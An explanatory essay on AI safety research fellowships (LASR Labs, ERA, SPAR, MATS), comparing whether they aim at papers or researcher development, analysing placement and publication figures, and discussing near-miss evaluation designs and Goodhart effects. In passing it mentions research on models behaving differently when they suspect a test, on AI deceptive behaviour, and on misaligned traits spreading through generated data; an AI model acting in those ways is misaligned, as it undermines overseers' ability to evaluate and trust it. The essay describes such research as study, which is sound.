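# Should AI safety fellowships aim at publications or at developing researchers?

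## What do these programmes do, and what does each say it aims at?

An AI safety fellowship is a fixed-term programme, usually two to six months long, in which newcomers do supervised research on the dangers of advanced AI. Some fellows study technical questions, such as whether a language model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Others work on policy questions, such as how governments might verify compliance with an international agreement on AI. Participants are called fellows, though SPAR calls them "mentees" and MATS used to call them "scholars". The experienced researchers who guide their projects are called mentors, or "supervisors" at LASR.

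People who run, fund and mentor on these programmes disagree about what they are for. Some want a finished paper that outsiders can judge, while others care more about what the fellow learns, which may not show for years. Four programmes cover most of the range of opinion: London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs; ERA, in Cambridge; the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which is online; and MATS, in Berkeley and London.

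### Who takes part, who helps and who pays

The programmes have few formal entry requirements. ERA requires only that fellows be 18 or older, and SPAR does not require research experience. LASR Labs has taken undergraduates, engineers who had spent a decade at Google, and people with PhDs in chemistry or physics who had never worked on AI safety. Not all fellows are new to the field, though. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists 24 people, including several undergraduates, a former AI adviser to the Spanish prime minister's office, and a researcher with a doctorate in alignment (the study of making AI systems do what people intend) who had already completed both LASR and MATS.

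Fellows may meet their mentors for as little as an hour a week. ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* promises a weekly one-hour call in which the mentor comments on the work and suggests useful reading. MATS's *Summer 2026* also gives a minimum of an hour a week, with more contact by message, though fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group that hosts some of them, often get two or three hours. Both programmes also employ research managers, who follow each project and help when it gets stuck. SPAR asks mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week and looks for people with about the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, so someone who recently trained at MATS can mentor at SPAR.

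Philanthropic grants cover much of the cost, and the three full-time programmes pay their fellows. For early 2027, LASR offers £15,000 for living expenses, plus food and flights. ERA offers £10,000, and its fellows find their own housing. MATS pays $6,400 a month, houses and feeds its fellows, and provides up to $16,000 a month for computing time on technical projects. LASR and MATS have both raised their pay. LASR's stipend was £11,000 in summer 2026, and MATS paid $5,000 a month in autumn 2026. SPAR described itself in 2025 as a volunteer programme.

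SPAR is also by far the largest of the four. Kairos, the organisation that runs it, counted 309 fellows on 80 projects in autumn 2025. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, and later that year Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people in a single round. LASR is much smaller, with 39 participants in 2025, according to *Operations Associate*, a job advertisement from Arcadia Impact, the charity that runs it.

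### What a fellow can have at the end

Three kinds of result come up again and again in arguments about fellowships.

A *legible output* is work that a stranger can judge without knowing the author, such as a paper, report or poster. Anyone can post a *preprint*, a paper that has had no review. A *workshop paper* has passed light review for a side event, often one attached to a big conference. A *conference paper* has been accepted into the main programme of a conference such as NeurIPS, a leading machine learning venue. People call all three "published", so the word is a poor guide to how much scrutiny a paper has had.

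*Researcher development* means lasting gains in skill, judgement, knowledge and contacts, whether or not a paper results. Discussions of judgement are often about *research taste*, the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth the time.

*Fit-testing* means having a person try research to find out whether they suit it and want to do it. For example, a software engineer might spend three months studying the inside of a neural network and learn that she would much rather write policy. That is a good result for her and arguably for the field, even though she may have produced nothing an outsider could assess.

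The table shows what each programme offers and requires. The dates are for rounds starting in January 2027, except in SPAR's row, which describes the spring 2026 round.

| Programme | Length | Size | Pay | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks, full-time | Teams of 3–4; 39 people in 2025 | £15,000 | A paper, submitted as a preprint, workshop paper or conference paper |
| ERA | 10 weeks, full-time | 30–35 | £10,000 | A symposium talk and a written output in any fitting format |
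| SPAR | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week | 130+ projects | None (volunteer, by its 2025 description) | Midterm and final reports (2025 rule) |
| MATS | 12 weeks, full-time | 120 in summer 2026 | $19,200 plus housing and meals | A research plan midway and a symposium talk |

### LASR: one team, one paper

LASR is the clearest example of a programme organised around output. Three or four fellows and a supervisor take one project from a research question to a submitted paper. In its Winter 2027 call, LASR contrasts this with programmes built on individual mentorship or "open-ended exploration". In its earlier call, for Summer 2026, LASR described the same teams and compulsory paper but did not draw this contrast, and it recommended the programme to people hoping to publish in academia.

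LASR requires each team to finish a paper, but a preprint is enough, so the paper doesn't have to pass peer review. At forty hours a week, a team of three or four people spends between 1,440 and 1,920 hours on its paper over twelve weeks. LASR gives this as one of its attractions, saying that a full-time team can reach a level of rigour that would otherwise be hard to get.

LASR's fellows spend a "week 0" before those twelve weeks studying a handful of possible projects, criticising them, and learning how each research agenda is supposed to lead to something useful. At the end of the week they state their preferences and LASR sorts them into teams. LASR reasons that two projects carried out equally well can differ enormously in how much they matter, so choosing the question is part of the research. It also says that learning to choose well often takes many years, so one week with a short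 list can only teach so much. Still, the week suggests that LASR aims at more than papers, since staff could save the time by assigning the projects themselves.

LASR Labs also presents the paper as a means to a job. It says the programme should help fellows move into full-time AI safety work by giving them a published result and "evidence that you can do research". It recommends itself to people who want to develop research taste or learn about many kinds of project in depth. Arcadia Impact, writing for job applicants rather than would-be fellows, describes LASR as a training programme that prepares people for careers in technical AI safety, rather than putting research output first.

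### ERA: a problem of one's own

ERA focuses more on the fellow. Its staff write in *Alumni outcomes* that fellows get wide scope to take ownership of a concrete research problem, along with "the space to think deeply and develop their own views". They say alumni should take away skills, knowledge and networks, and they hope the research directions will outlast the ten weeks.

ERA first chooses its fellows, then works with them on project ideas, and only then looks for a mentor whose expertise suits the project. Fellows therefore don't join to help with someone's existing research agenda. They can suggest mentors, but ERA makes the match.

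ERA asks every fellow to present at a closing symposium and submit a written output. Depending on the project, this can be a policy brief, a technical report, an attempt to replicate someone else's result, documented code, or a strategy for founding an organisation. ERA says it holds this work to a standard of "rigour, decision-usefulness, and clarity". Fellows decide whether to publish, and mentors advise those who want to on where and when. This flexibility seems sensible for a programme in which most fellows work on some form of governance, since a brief that reaches the right official may achieve more than a workshop paper.

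Many of them publish anyway. ERA's *Research projects* includes a benchmark of how well language models cooperate and a study of ways to verify international AI agreements. ERA tells applicants in *About the Fellowship* that many alumni have published at venues such as NeurIPS, and its home page lists "Build your research portfolio" as a benefit. A 2024 fellow says the programme let them explore a new research area and test their fit for it. ERA chose this testimonial to attract applicants, so it is evidence of what ERA wants to be known for, not of how often fellows do this.

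### SPAR: an open door and a compulsory report

SPAR is remote and fits around a degree or a job, and many of its fellows have never done research. It invites them to build skills and to "learn whether this path is right for you". Few programmes, if any, say more directly that fellows can use them to test their fit. In early 2025 SPAR also told its more junior mentors that they could use the programme to test their own fit for leading research.

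According to the same 2025 description, SPAR required a midterm report and a final report, with an optional poster session, because it thought it important that fellows and mentors alike have "legible outputs" from the project. Its 2026 material puts less emphasis on the reports and more on a closing Demo Day, an online mini-conference where fellows show their work to AI safety organisations and compete for prizes. The reasoning seems much the same. A beginner with no record needs something to show, and SPAR says the work serves as a "strong signal for future opportunities".

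Mentors have a stake in the output too. SPAR offers them extra capacity for their own projects and lets them choose their fellows and specify what each project requires. A mentor who spends several hours a week to get research done will probably want it finished, whatever the fellow's goals are.

SPAR also says that most projects lead to published papers or preprints. That is striking for a part-time programme, since 5 to 20 hours a week over thirteen weeks is only 65 to 260 hours per fellow, a small fraction of what a LASR team spends on one paper. The claim is easier to believe because it includes preprints, which no journal or conference has to accept, and because many fellows and mentors keep working together after the three months end.

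### MATS: getting people into the field

MATS describes itself as an educational research nonprofit whose mission is to fix a bottleneck in the supply of people for AI alignment and security research. Its staff have said the main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. Not all of these careers are in research. Since autumn 2026, MATS has also had a track for people who want to found organisations or build up the field in other ways.

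MATS doesn't require a paper. The "main deliverables" listed in its *Frequently asked questions* are traditionally a research plan about halfway through the programme and a presentation at the end. The closing event described in MATS's *Summer 2025* had ten spotlight talks and a poster session for every project. These outputs are legible, but they require much less of a fellow than a submitted paper does.

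MATS papers tend to come after the twelve-week programme. Fellows can apply to stay on for another 6 to 12 months with funding and a mentor, and roughly 80% of recent applicants have succeeded. The twelve weeks therefore serve partly as a trial for the extension. MATS says that fellows working with its largest group of mentors, which includes researchers from the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research, frequently get this support to complete their projects. It says these extended projects usually lead to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. A MATS paper may therefore reflect a year of work, which matters when comparing it with LASR's papers.

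How much freedom a fellow has depends on the mentor. One cybersecurity group sets the project's direction and leaves the tactics to the fellow. A mentor in agent foundations, a mathematical and philosophical branch of the field, discusses topics with each fellow and aims to settle on one by the second week. The large group that includes Anthropic opens with a session where dozens of researchers pitch projects. Fellows then have about a week to try some out before ranking them. This is close to LASR's week 0, but the programme doesn't require a paper.

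### Requiring, selecting and judging

All four programmes aim to produce good research and better researchers. Asking which of them "aims at papers" is not very informative, because the question combines three decisions that a programme can make separately: what to require of its fellows, whom to select, and what to be judged by.

Requirements shape how fellows spend their time. A programme could require a paper purely because finishing one is good training, and never count the papers afterwards. It could also require a written product but leave the form open, as ERA does.

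None of these programmes requires applicants to have published a paper. For its empirical track, MATS uses standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill, and then mentors rank the applicants they want. ERA says it values "reasoning transparency and epistemic humility above all else", meaning that applicants should show how they reached a view and how sure they are of it. LASR looks for technical ability, a willingness to experiment, and clear communication. It expects successful applicants to have some relevant experience, which may be in research or in a machine learning job.

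Funders and future applicants do most of the judging of the programme itself, and papers are part of what programmes advertise to them. MATS doesn't require a paper, but the headline figures it shows applicants are the share of its alumni working in the field, the number of publications, and the number of citations. LASR, which does require a paper, advertises both conference acceptances and the share of alumni who found work in AI safety. SPAR mentions NeurIPS and job offers together.

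Separating these decisions makes some combinations of views easier to understand. A mentor might approve of LASR's compulsory paper because beginners need a deadline, but still think the number of papers is weak evidence of whether LASR works. A funder might trust publications as evidence about a programme but want admissions staff to ignore applicants' publications, because an applicant who already has several probably needs the fellowship least.

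## What do the outcome figures show about papers and careers?

Paper counts and *placement rates* (the share of former fellows who work in AI safety at some later date) look good for nearly every programme that reports them. But they are weak evidence of what the programmes contributed, because fellowships select able and motivated people who might have done well anyway.

### Papers

The most detailed public survey covers fairly old cohorts. In early to mid 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four rounds, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, what they had done since. 72 alumni (46%) responded, and 68% of them had published alignment research during or after the programme. The most common publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum without peer review where alignment researchers share work.

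MATS also asked whether these publications would have existed without the programme, and 78% said "possibly" or "probably" not. This can't be 78% of all 72 people, since only 68% had published anything. A fellow who thought there was a one in five chance that the paper depended on MATS could honestly have chosen "possibly". Fewer people reported effects on timing or quality. 10% said MATS brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said it made the quality "much higher".

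MATS staff said in 2026 that they were preparing an updated analysis, but the newer public figures are cumulative totals. In its announcement for autumn 2026, MATS counted more than 200 papers and 12,300 citations from over 500 researchers. An earlier MATS description gave more than 160 papers and 7,800 citations. Citations grew by more than half while papers grew by about a quarter. Old papers keep collecting citations, so the total would rise for a while even if nobody cited the newest fellows' work. Well-known mentors also co-wrote many of these papers, and people would read their work anyway.

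MATS papers tend to come out of the extension, so a count of them also depends on when it is made. After the main programme of early 2024, 36 fellows stayed on for about four months. According to MATS, around 75% of them published a paper, blog post or codebase. Many said the extension was often the only part of MATS in which they produced legible work.

MATS says in one place that 57% of the whole extension cohort had peer-reviewed papers, and in another that 57% of those who published did, which would be only about 43% of the cohort. Either figure is respectable, but neither is a good guide to what an ordinary MATS fellow would achieve, because MATS selected 36 of the 50 extension applicants based on mentors' endorsements, funding and research plans. The count therefore probably leaves out the fellows with the least promising projects.

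LASR's results are harder to dismiss, because reviewers with no stake in the programme judged the papers. LASR Labs reports that NeurIPS accepted half the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. In its later call for applicants, it mentions three papers in the main conference at NeurIPS 2025, including one chosen for a talk. If these are the same papers, the cohort wrote about six, and one more rejection would have cut the acceptance rate from 50% to 33%. The result is still impressive for teams that had twelve weeks to write a paper, but some of the credit must go to their supervisors, many of whom work at places like Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute.

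### Careers

The placement rates below look similar, but they count different things.

| Group | Share in AI safety | What counts | Whom the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four cohorts | 78% | A job, internship or independent research on alignment or control | 72 survey respondents |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | 61% full-time, 22% partly | Work on AI safety about five months later | 18 people |
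| MATS, recent headline figure | 80% | Working directly in AI safety or security | Alumni who finished before 2025 |
| LASR Labs | 90% | Having "gone on to work" in AI safety or security | Previous cohorts; no number given |
| Nine fellowships together | About 80% | Working in AI safety, by informal judgement | Alumni with public LinkedIn profiles |

LASR's 90% counts people who have "gone on to work" in safety, which may include some who have since left, while MATS's 80% describes what alumni do now. LASR also hasn't published a method or an impact report for its figure, so the ten-point gap is no reason to think that LASR's compulsory paper leads to better careers.

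"Working in AI safety" can also mean precarious work. In the 2024 survey, 49% of respondents had a job or internship in alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. An independent researcher might have a generous grant and a clear agenda, or be living on savings while applying for jobs. Of the 18 people MATS followed up with after the spring 2024 extension, a third were doing independent research and three were unemployed. Most fellows had hoped to join a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to do so and succeeded. One person got a technical job at such a company, but not on safety.

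Low response rates make the figures even less reliable. MATS received 72 answers, a 46% response rate, so it surveyed about 157 alumni. The true placement rate would have been about 36% if all the non-respondents had left the field, and about 90% if they were all working in it. Both extremes are implausible, but people who have left AI safety are probably less likely to fill in a survey about it.

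LinkedIn avoids this problem because people don't have to answer any questions. On the site, 647 profiles list at least one of nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA and GovAI, a programme for research on AI governance. About 80% of these people seem to work in AI safety. That estimate comes from quickly sorting the profiles, partly with AI tools and partly by eye, without a formal definition of an AI safety job. The profiles cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention a fellowship. About 4.5% were at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams, which matters if you think such work makes AI more dangerous.

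The same profiles show that 21.5% of alumni did at least one other fellowship. ERA seems to lead into other programmes, as 20% of its alumni did another fellowship afterwards, while about 10% had done one before. MATS has the opposite pattern, with 15% before and 7% after. Some people take six months to change careers rather than three, so needing two fellowships isn't necessarily a bad sign. But several programmes can then count the same person's job as a success. Someone who does SPAR and then MATS before joining a safety team improves the placement rate of both, and neither rate shows which programme led to the job.

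### Would they have got there anyway?

A programme's *counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a fellowship admits 100 people and 80 of them work in AI safety two years later. That 80% placement rate doesn't show how many people the fellowship added to the field. It added 30 if 50 of the 80 would have found such work anyway, but only two if 78 would have.

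Selection could produce a high rate. A programme attracts people who already care about AI safety, then picks those with the best technical skills, the clearest thinking and often some relevant experience. Employers look for the same qualities, so the people it admits would have had better prospects than the people it rejected even if the programme had never run. Paper counts have the same problem, because a strong applicant might have written a paper in those three months anyway, alone or with a university supervisor.

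In the MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. This suggests they had a good chance of entering the field by another route, since they were keen and could afford three months without pay. But without a mentor, they might have spent a year on an unpromising idea.

Selection also makes it hard to compare programmes with different aims. LASR recommends its programme to people who want to join a technical safety team within a year, so its placement rate should be high even if it teaches them little. SPAR's placement rate falls whenever a beginner tries research and sensibly decides against it. Funders who judged the programmes by these rates would reward LASR for taking people who were already closer to a job.

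Some alumni give convincing accounts of what a fellowship changed. One respondent to the MATS survey wrote that Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". A 2025 fellow quoted by ERA credits the programme with a large effect on a project called Deep Ignorance, because advice from ERA's staff, speakers and other fellows led the team to focus on getting the work in front of people at frontier AI companies. These stories deserve some weight because the people involved know details that statistics leave out. But programmes choose which stories to publish, and nobody can observe what the alumni would have done without the fellowship.

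A fellow may add little to the field if someone just as good would otherwise have taken the job, even if the fellow would never have found the field alone. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring needs, describes strong pipelines for young technical researchers and a shortage of senior people who could mentor them. Research programmes may produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. If junior researchers are plentiful, many placements will only change which of several good candidates gets the job. A fellowship that produced fewer researchers but more future mentors might then do more for the field, even with a lower placement rate.

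### Comparing fellows with people who just missed out

Programmes could learn much more from data they already have. They reject most applicants, usually after scoring them, and keep the contact details. They could therefore run a *near-miss comparison*, which compares people just above the admission line with people just below it.

Applicants a point or two apart are probably about equally promising, particularly as ratings of junior researchers are noisy. If those just above the line do much better later, the programme is a likely reason. The steps would be:

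1. Take the scores from past rounds and find the applicants closest to the line on each side.
2. Fix the outcome before looking at any results. A sensible choice is full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure.
3. Look up both groups in public sources such as LinkedIn and conference proceedings, ideally using someone who doesn't know who got in.
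4. Compare the groups.

If 75% of narrowly admitted applicants and 60% of narrowly rejected applicants work in the field, the programme's effect on applicants near the admission cutoff is about 15 percentage points. The 60% estimates how many of the narrowly admitted would be working in the field without the programme.

A more careful version, called a *regression discontinuity design*, also uses applicants further from the admission cutoff. The analyst plots outcomes against application scores and fits one curve to rejected applicants and another to admitted ones. Outcomes should improve gradually as scores rise, so a sudden jump at the cutoff is the estimated effect of getting in. Economists have used this method to study research grants and start-up accelerators, where, as with fellowships, many people apply and a score helps decide who gets in.

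As of 2026, none of 17 AI safety talent programmes, including LASR, ERA, SPAR and MATS, had published a comparison with applicants who narrowly missed selection or with any other control group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began. ML4Good, a training programme outside that group, has since published an assessment with a response rate, its costs and its caveats, and it hopes to add a comparison group for its next cohort. Funders may know more than the public, since MATS staff say that Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results.

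The most basic problem with the design is sample size. If the true rates were 80% for people just above the line and 65% for people just below, a study with 30 people in each group would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points on the difference, so it could easily miss the real 15-point effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a study would need roughly 135 people in each group. LASR had only 39 participants in 2025, and most of them were presumably not borderline cases. Several programmes would have to pool their data, and the result would then describe fellowships in general rather than any one programme.

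Some programmes also lack a clear cutoff between accepted and rejected applicants. At MATS, mentors choose their own fellows, so one mentor may narrowly reject someone with a higher score than a person another mentor accepts. Other programmes set an absolute standard and adjust the cohort size to fit. Rejected applicants may also get into a different fellowship. The study would then be comparing one fellowship with another, and a small difference wouldn't mean that fellowships are useless. Programmes would also need applicants' consent, or some other legal basis, to use their application data for research.

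A near-miss comparison would reveal little about the strongest fellows, who were never close to rejection. Staff at ML4Good think this is a serious gap. They say they run each course mostly for the best three of about fifteen participants, whom they often expect to achieve more than the other twelve combined. These people may also need the programme least, because they would enter the field anyway. This probably varies a lot from person to person. A near-miss comparison could help a funder decide whether MATS should take 130 fellows instead of 120, but it couldn't settle whether MATS should exist.

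### Speed, screening and the cost of finding out

MATS staff object that this kind of analysis measures the wrong thing. Their main goal is speed, so they don't mind if many of their fellows would have reached the field eventually. If powerful AI is only a few years away, bringing a good researcher into the field a year sooner could be worth a lot. This aim is reasonable, but it can be tested in the same way, by measuring the time from admission decision to first safety job for applicants on both sides of the admission cutoff. The existing evidence on speed is modest. Only 24% of the answers in the 2024 survey put the gain for a publication at a month or more.

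MATS staff are more sceptical of randomised trials. A programme would find, say, 200 applicants good enough to admit, choose 100 of them at random, and follow everyone for several years. Because selection would be random, the trial would cover the strongest applicants as well as the borderline ones. MATS staff object that their mentors are unpaid volunteers who choose whom to work with, and that good mentors are much scarcer than good fellows. Giving a mentor a weaker fellow could waste the mentor's time and perhaps lead the mentor to leave. They add that the results they care about most, such as new organisations and field-defining research, take 6 to 18 months to appear, which is a long wait if only a few years remain.

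These are good reasons not to hand out all of MATS's places by lottery. They don't apply to a near-miss study of past rounds, which wouldn't change any mentor's choices and would use outcomes that have already had time to appear. The main drawbacks would be the staff time it takes and the risk of an embarrassing answer. A programme could also draw lots for only its last few places, among applicants it can't tell apart. That would be fairer than ranking one of them 120th and another 121st without good grounds.

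Another objection is that selection is itself useful. Employers have to find a few good people among many applicants, and a MATS or LASR fellow has already passed a demanding admissions process, so a fellowship could save the field a lot of work even if it taught nobody anything. That seems right, but screening alone would be a poor reason to pay for three months of housing, stipends and mentoring, when a shared application test would cost much less. A stronger argument is that watching someone do research for three months reveals more than any test. To find out how much this helps employers, researchers could ask hiring managers who else was on the shortlist and what they would have done without the fellow.

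### Skill

None of the figures so far measures whether fellows became better researchers, and the nearest evidence is self-reported. When MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them in job applications, 49% said it had increased their research or technical skills and 38% said it had given them legible career capital, meaning credentials and work that an employer could easily judge. That slightly favours development over papers, but the sample is too small for the difference to be strong evidence. Skills and papers are also hard to separate. One respondent credited a job in alignment to both "the skills I built and workshop paper I produced".

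About 82% of alumni described their peers as the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Nearly two thirds met a research collaborator. One former fellow said the most useful thing was quickly absorbing how experienced researchers see the field. Another complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk had taken quite a bit of time away from research. A count of papers would not capture any of this, except perhaps years later.

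Programmes have collected other reports of this kind. After summer 2023, MATS reported that the average fellow felt they had gained 22 productive hours from the staff who supported them. But hours gained don't measure skill, and people are poor judges of their own progress. Programmes would get a better measure by giving fellows a research task at the start and a similar one at the end, and having outside researchers mark both without knowing which was which. Rejected applicants could do the same tasks, to show how much people improve in three months without the fellowship.

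The same approach could test whether programmes built around a paper produce better researchers than programmes that leave fellows more freedom. LASR and MATS both recruit people who want to do technical research, and some of them would be happy with either programme. If both accepted such a person, a coin toss could decide which one they joined. Nobody would lose a place, and after a few rounds the programmes could compare what the two groups could do. No programme has yet published a test like this.

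## What is a paper good for, and what goes wrong when papers become the target?

Funders and employers lack direct measures of skill, so they often look at papers instead. Papers are useful evidence of skill, and writing one is good practice. But a programme that tries to maximise its paper count may choose worse projects and less suitable fellows.

### The case for papers

Finishing a paper takes a fellow through the whole research cycle. Someone who stops after a promising first experiment hasn't yet had to rule out boring explanations for the result, decide which further experiments are worth running, or explain the work to people who know nothing about it. Fellows in the spring 2024 MATS extension said they had only just built up momentum in the main programme and were far from publishable results. The extra months let them practise the later stages.

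A paper also gives strangers a chance to find mistakes. In a debate about AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme for people new to the field, one alignment researcher called peer review a basic check that work is "real", meaning novel, well communicated and above a minimum standard. Reviewers often disagree, though. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, Lawrence Chan mentions a paper from Redwood Research that initially got scores of 3, 5 and 9. A fellow can learn from reviewers' comments without taking the verdict too seriously.

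Other researchers can build on a published result. Fellows in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship that aims to produce public outputs, studied "subliminal learning". They had a language model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers, and the second model picked up the preference. Misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way. If the fellows hadn't published this, they would have learned just as much, but nobody else would have known to look for the problem.

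Finally, a newcomer may have no well-known researcher to vouch for them. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports that 75% of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a successful alignment career when they finished the programme. But a paper isn't enough by itself. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that mentors in the next round judged 77% of the fellows they evaluated capable of achieving a top conference paper, but only 41% capable of getting a job offer from an AI safety team.

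The main drawback of writing papers is the time it takes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that moves too fast for traditional peer review, and researchers who are reluctant to write papers because they expect human-level AI soon.

### When the measure becomes the target

*Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (Fire and Guestrin, 2018) quotes Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". One of its examples is the New York police manipulating crime reports to improve the crime statistics. Similarly, a fellowship's paper count is less informative when staff pick projects to raise it than when they ignore it.

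Fire and Guestrin looked for signs of Goodhart's law in records of more than 120 million academic papers. They found that papers had become shorter, author lists longer and self-citations more common, and concluded that researchers were optimising for the metrics. These trends fit Goodhart's law, but they could have other causes. Author lists, for example, may be longer because research needs bigger teams than it used to.

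*More Papers, Not More Output* (Leibel, 2026) compares scientists who began publishing in the late 1990s with those who began in the early 2010s. Depending on the field, the later group published 22% to 46% more papers in their first ten years, but those papers had 39% to 62% more authors. After Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its coauthors, output was roughly flat or falling in four of the five fields. It rose by 8% in chemistry and materials science, but that increase disappeared under other reasonable assumptions. So young scientists' longer publication lists mostly come from sharing papers with more people, which weakens the common story that pressure to publish has made each of them produce more work.

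If *N* researchers write *P* different papers with *k* authors each, the average CV lists *P* × *k* / *N* papers.

### An invented example: sixteen fellows, four papers

If a fellowship puts 16 fellows into four teams of four and each team writes one paper, every fellow adds a paper to their CV. The programme can truthfully advertise that 100% of its fellows have published, even though it has produced only four papers, or 0.25 per fellow.

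Now suppose each team adds another team's members as coauthors in return for comments on a draft. Each paper now has eight authors and every fellow has two papers, but the programme has still produced only four.

Neither figure shows who did the work. Leibel uses a version of an index that gives more credit to earlier-listed authors. The index's basic form splits the credit for a four-author paper into shares of about 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. That may be more accurate than equal shares, but it is still a guess based on name order, and it doesn't work well for teams with several joint first authors.

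A low number of papers per fellow isn't necessarily bad, as four people may write a much better paper together than any of them could alone. But "100% have published" would be equally true if the 16 fellows had written 16 papers, so a programme could report the number of different papers alongside the share of fellows who are authors.

### Safe projects and ambitious ones

A paper target can also affect which projects fellows choose. A hypothetical team could run an existing safety test on some new models, with a 90% chance of finishing a paper in time, or try to work out why models fail the test, with a 40% chance. The second project is more ambitious and would teach the fellows more, improving their research skill by 7 points on some scale, compared with 4 for the first.

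A programme that only counts papers should choose the safe project. The ambitious project gives 3 more points of skill but half a paper less on average, so it is the better choice for a programme that values a paper at less than 6 points of skill.

If all four teams in the earlier example choose ambitious projects, the programme can expect an average of 1.6 papers instead of 3.6, with about a 13% chance of getting none (0.6⁴, if the projects succeed or fail independently). A large funder can spread this risk over dozens of teams, but a fellow has only one project and, if it is ambitious, a 60% chance of leaving without a paper. It may therefore be rational for the fellow to choose a safer project even when the funder would prefer an ambitious one.

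Scientists seem to face a similar choice. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) studied which chemicals and chemical relationships researchers chose to investigate. Riskier work was more likely to have a high impact but also more likely to go unnoticed. Its average reward was higher, but not by enough to make up for the risk.

*The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) suggests that the way new scientists get jobs and form labs may weed out people who do high-risk work. It also cites an argument that research on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) needs especially innovative methods. If that's right, avoiding high-risk work does more harm in AI safety than in most fields.

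*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) discusses a study which found that the European Research Council, a large public funder, tended to select against high-risk proposals. But early-career researchers who won grants were more likely to take risks afterwards than unsuccessful applicants, while senior researchers showed no such effect. Secure funding may therefore make new researchers more willing to take risks, which is encouraging for fellowships.

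The evidence from fellowships is thin. In the 2024 MATS extension, which began on 1 April, the NeurIPS deadline fell on 22 May and a workshop deadline a week later. These dates tended to shape what fellows focused on, but nobody measured whether they made the projects shallower, and a deadline can help a stalled project too. MATS has also encouraged more ambitious projects. A fellow writes in *The serious people are in War Mode* that MATS was doubling its computing budget to $2,000 per fellow per week for this purpose.

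### Whom to admit and what to count

A programme can easily raise its paper count by admitting people who already publish. Anthropic, like the four programmes described earlier, doesn't require applicants to have papers, but reviewers may still prefer those who do. Chan lists publication counts among the things that stand out to reviewers despite being relatively weak indicators of research success.

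In software engineering research, *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* (2026) describes a vicious circle. Academics under pressure to publish have less time to judge the quality of other people's work, so employers select applicants by counting papers, and applicants submit more of them. In AI safety, students could come to feel they need a paper to enter a programme meant to teach them how to write one. This is an argument rather than a measured effect, but programmes could test it by publishing the share of new fellows who had papers when they applied, and whether that share is rising.

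What counts as a paper matters too. A programme that counts preprints, workshop papers and conference papers equally rewards the easiest option.

In the 1990s, Australia began paying universities partly according to how many papers they published. *Testing the trade-off between productivity and quality in research activities* (2018) cites Butler's finding that output rose while relative quality fell. But *Science of science* (2022) describes a later reanalysis that concluded both output and impact had risen. According to *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019), Butler replied that Australian output had grown in high-impact journals, but faster in lower-impact ones.

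Both sides may be partly right. *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (2023) finds that higher publication counts are associated with more citations but a smaller share of papers in top-ranked journals. Norway also rewarded publications, but it distinguished between higher and lower tiers of outlet, and *Science of science* reports no fall in impact there. Comparing two countries can't prove that the tiers made the difference, but the comparison gives fellowships a reason to report preprints, workshop papers and conference papers separately.

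In Italian data, scientists who published more also did better work. This suggests that good researchers tend to write more papers, which is why a paper count can be informative. But Italy hadn't yet tied funding to research evaluations, so the data don't show what happens once people are rewarded for the count.

Fellowships' own figures are often hard to interpret. Anthropic says that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows have published work from the programme. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a page for its students, gives an older figure, with over 80% of one cohort producing papers. The two figures cover different people, and "published work" may be a different category from "papers", so the lower recent figure doesn't necessarily mean that results got worse. Neither figure shows how many papers passed peer review.

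### Writing for reviewers

Giving conference papers more weight would also have a drawback, because conference reviewers mostly judge work as machine learning, and a paper can be novel and sound without doing much to make AI safer. An organiser of AI Safety Camp raised this objection and added that most groundbreaking AI safety research didn't first appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a whole field could drift this way. In the model, authors choose between exploratory work and work designed to get accepted, and reviewers choose between checking carefully and relying on superficial signs of quality. Work designed to get accepted has an advantage of α + β*y* over exploratory work, where *y* is the share of reviews that are superficial, α is the advantage when none are, and β is the amount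 added when all are.

Suppose α is −2 and β is 5. Exploration is then more rewarding when every review is careful, but acceptance-oriented work is more rewarding once more than 40% of reviews are superficial. If authors then submit more papers, which AI tools make easier, reviewers have more to read and stronger reasons to review superficially. Depending on where it started, the field can settle into either careful review with exploration or superficial review with polished papers, and the number of papers can look healthy in both cases.

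Liu and colleagues present this model, which uses illustrative inputs, as a warning rather than a forecast. They do cite an experiment that randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that highly novel proposals got lower scores.

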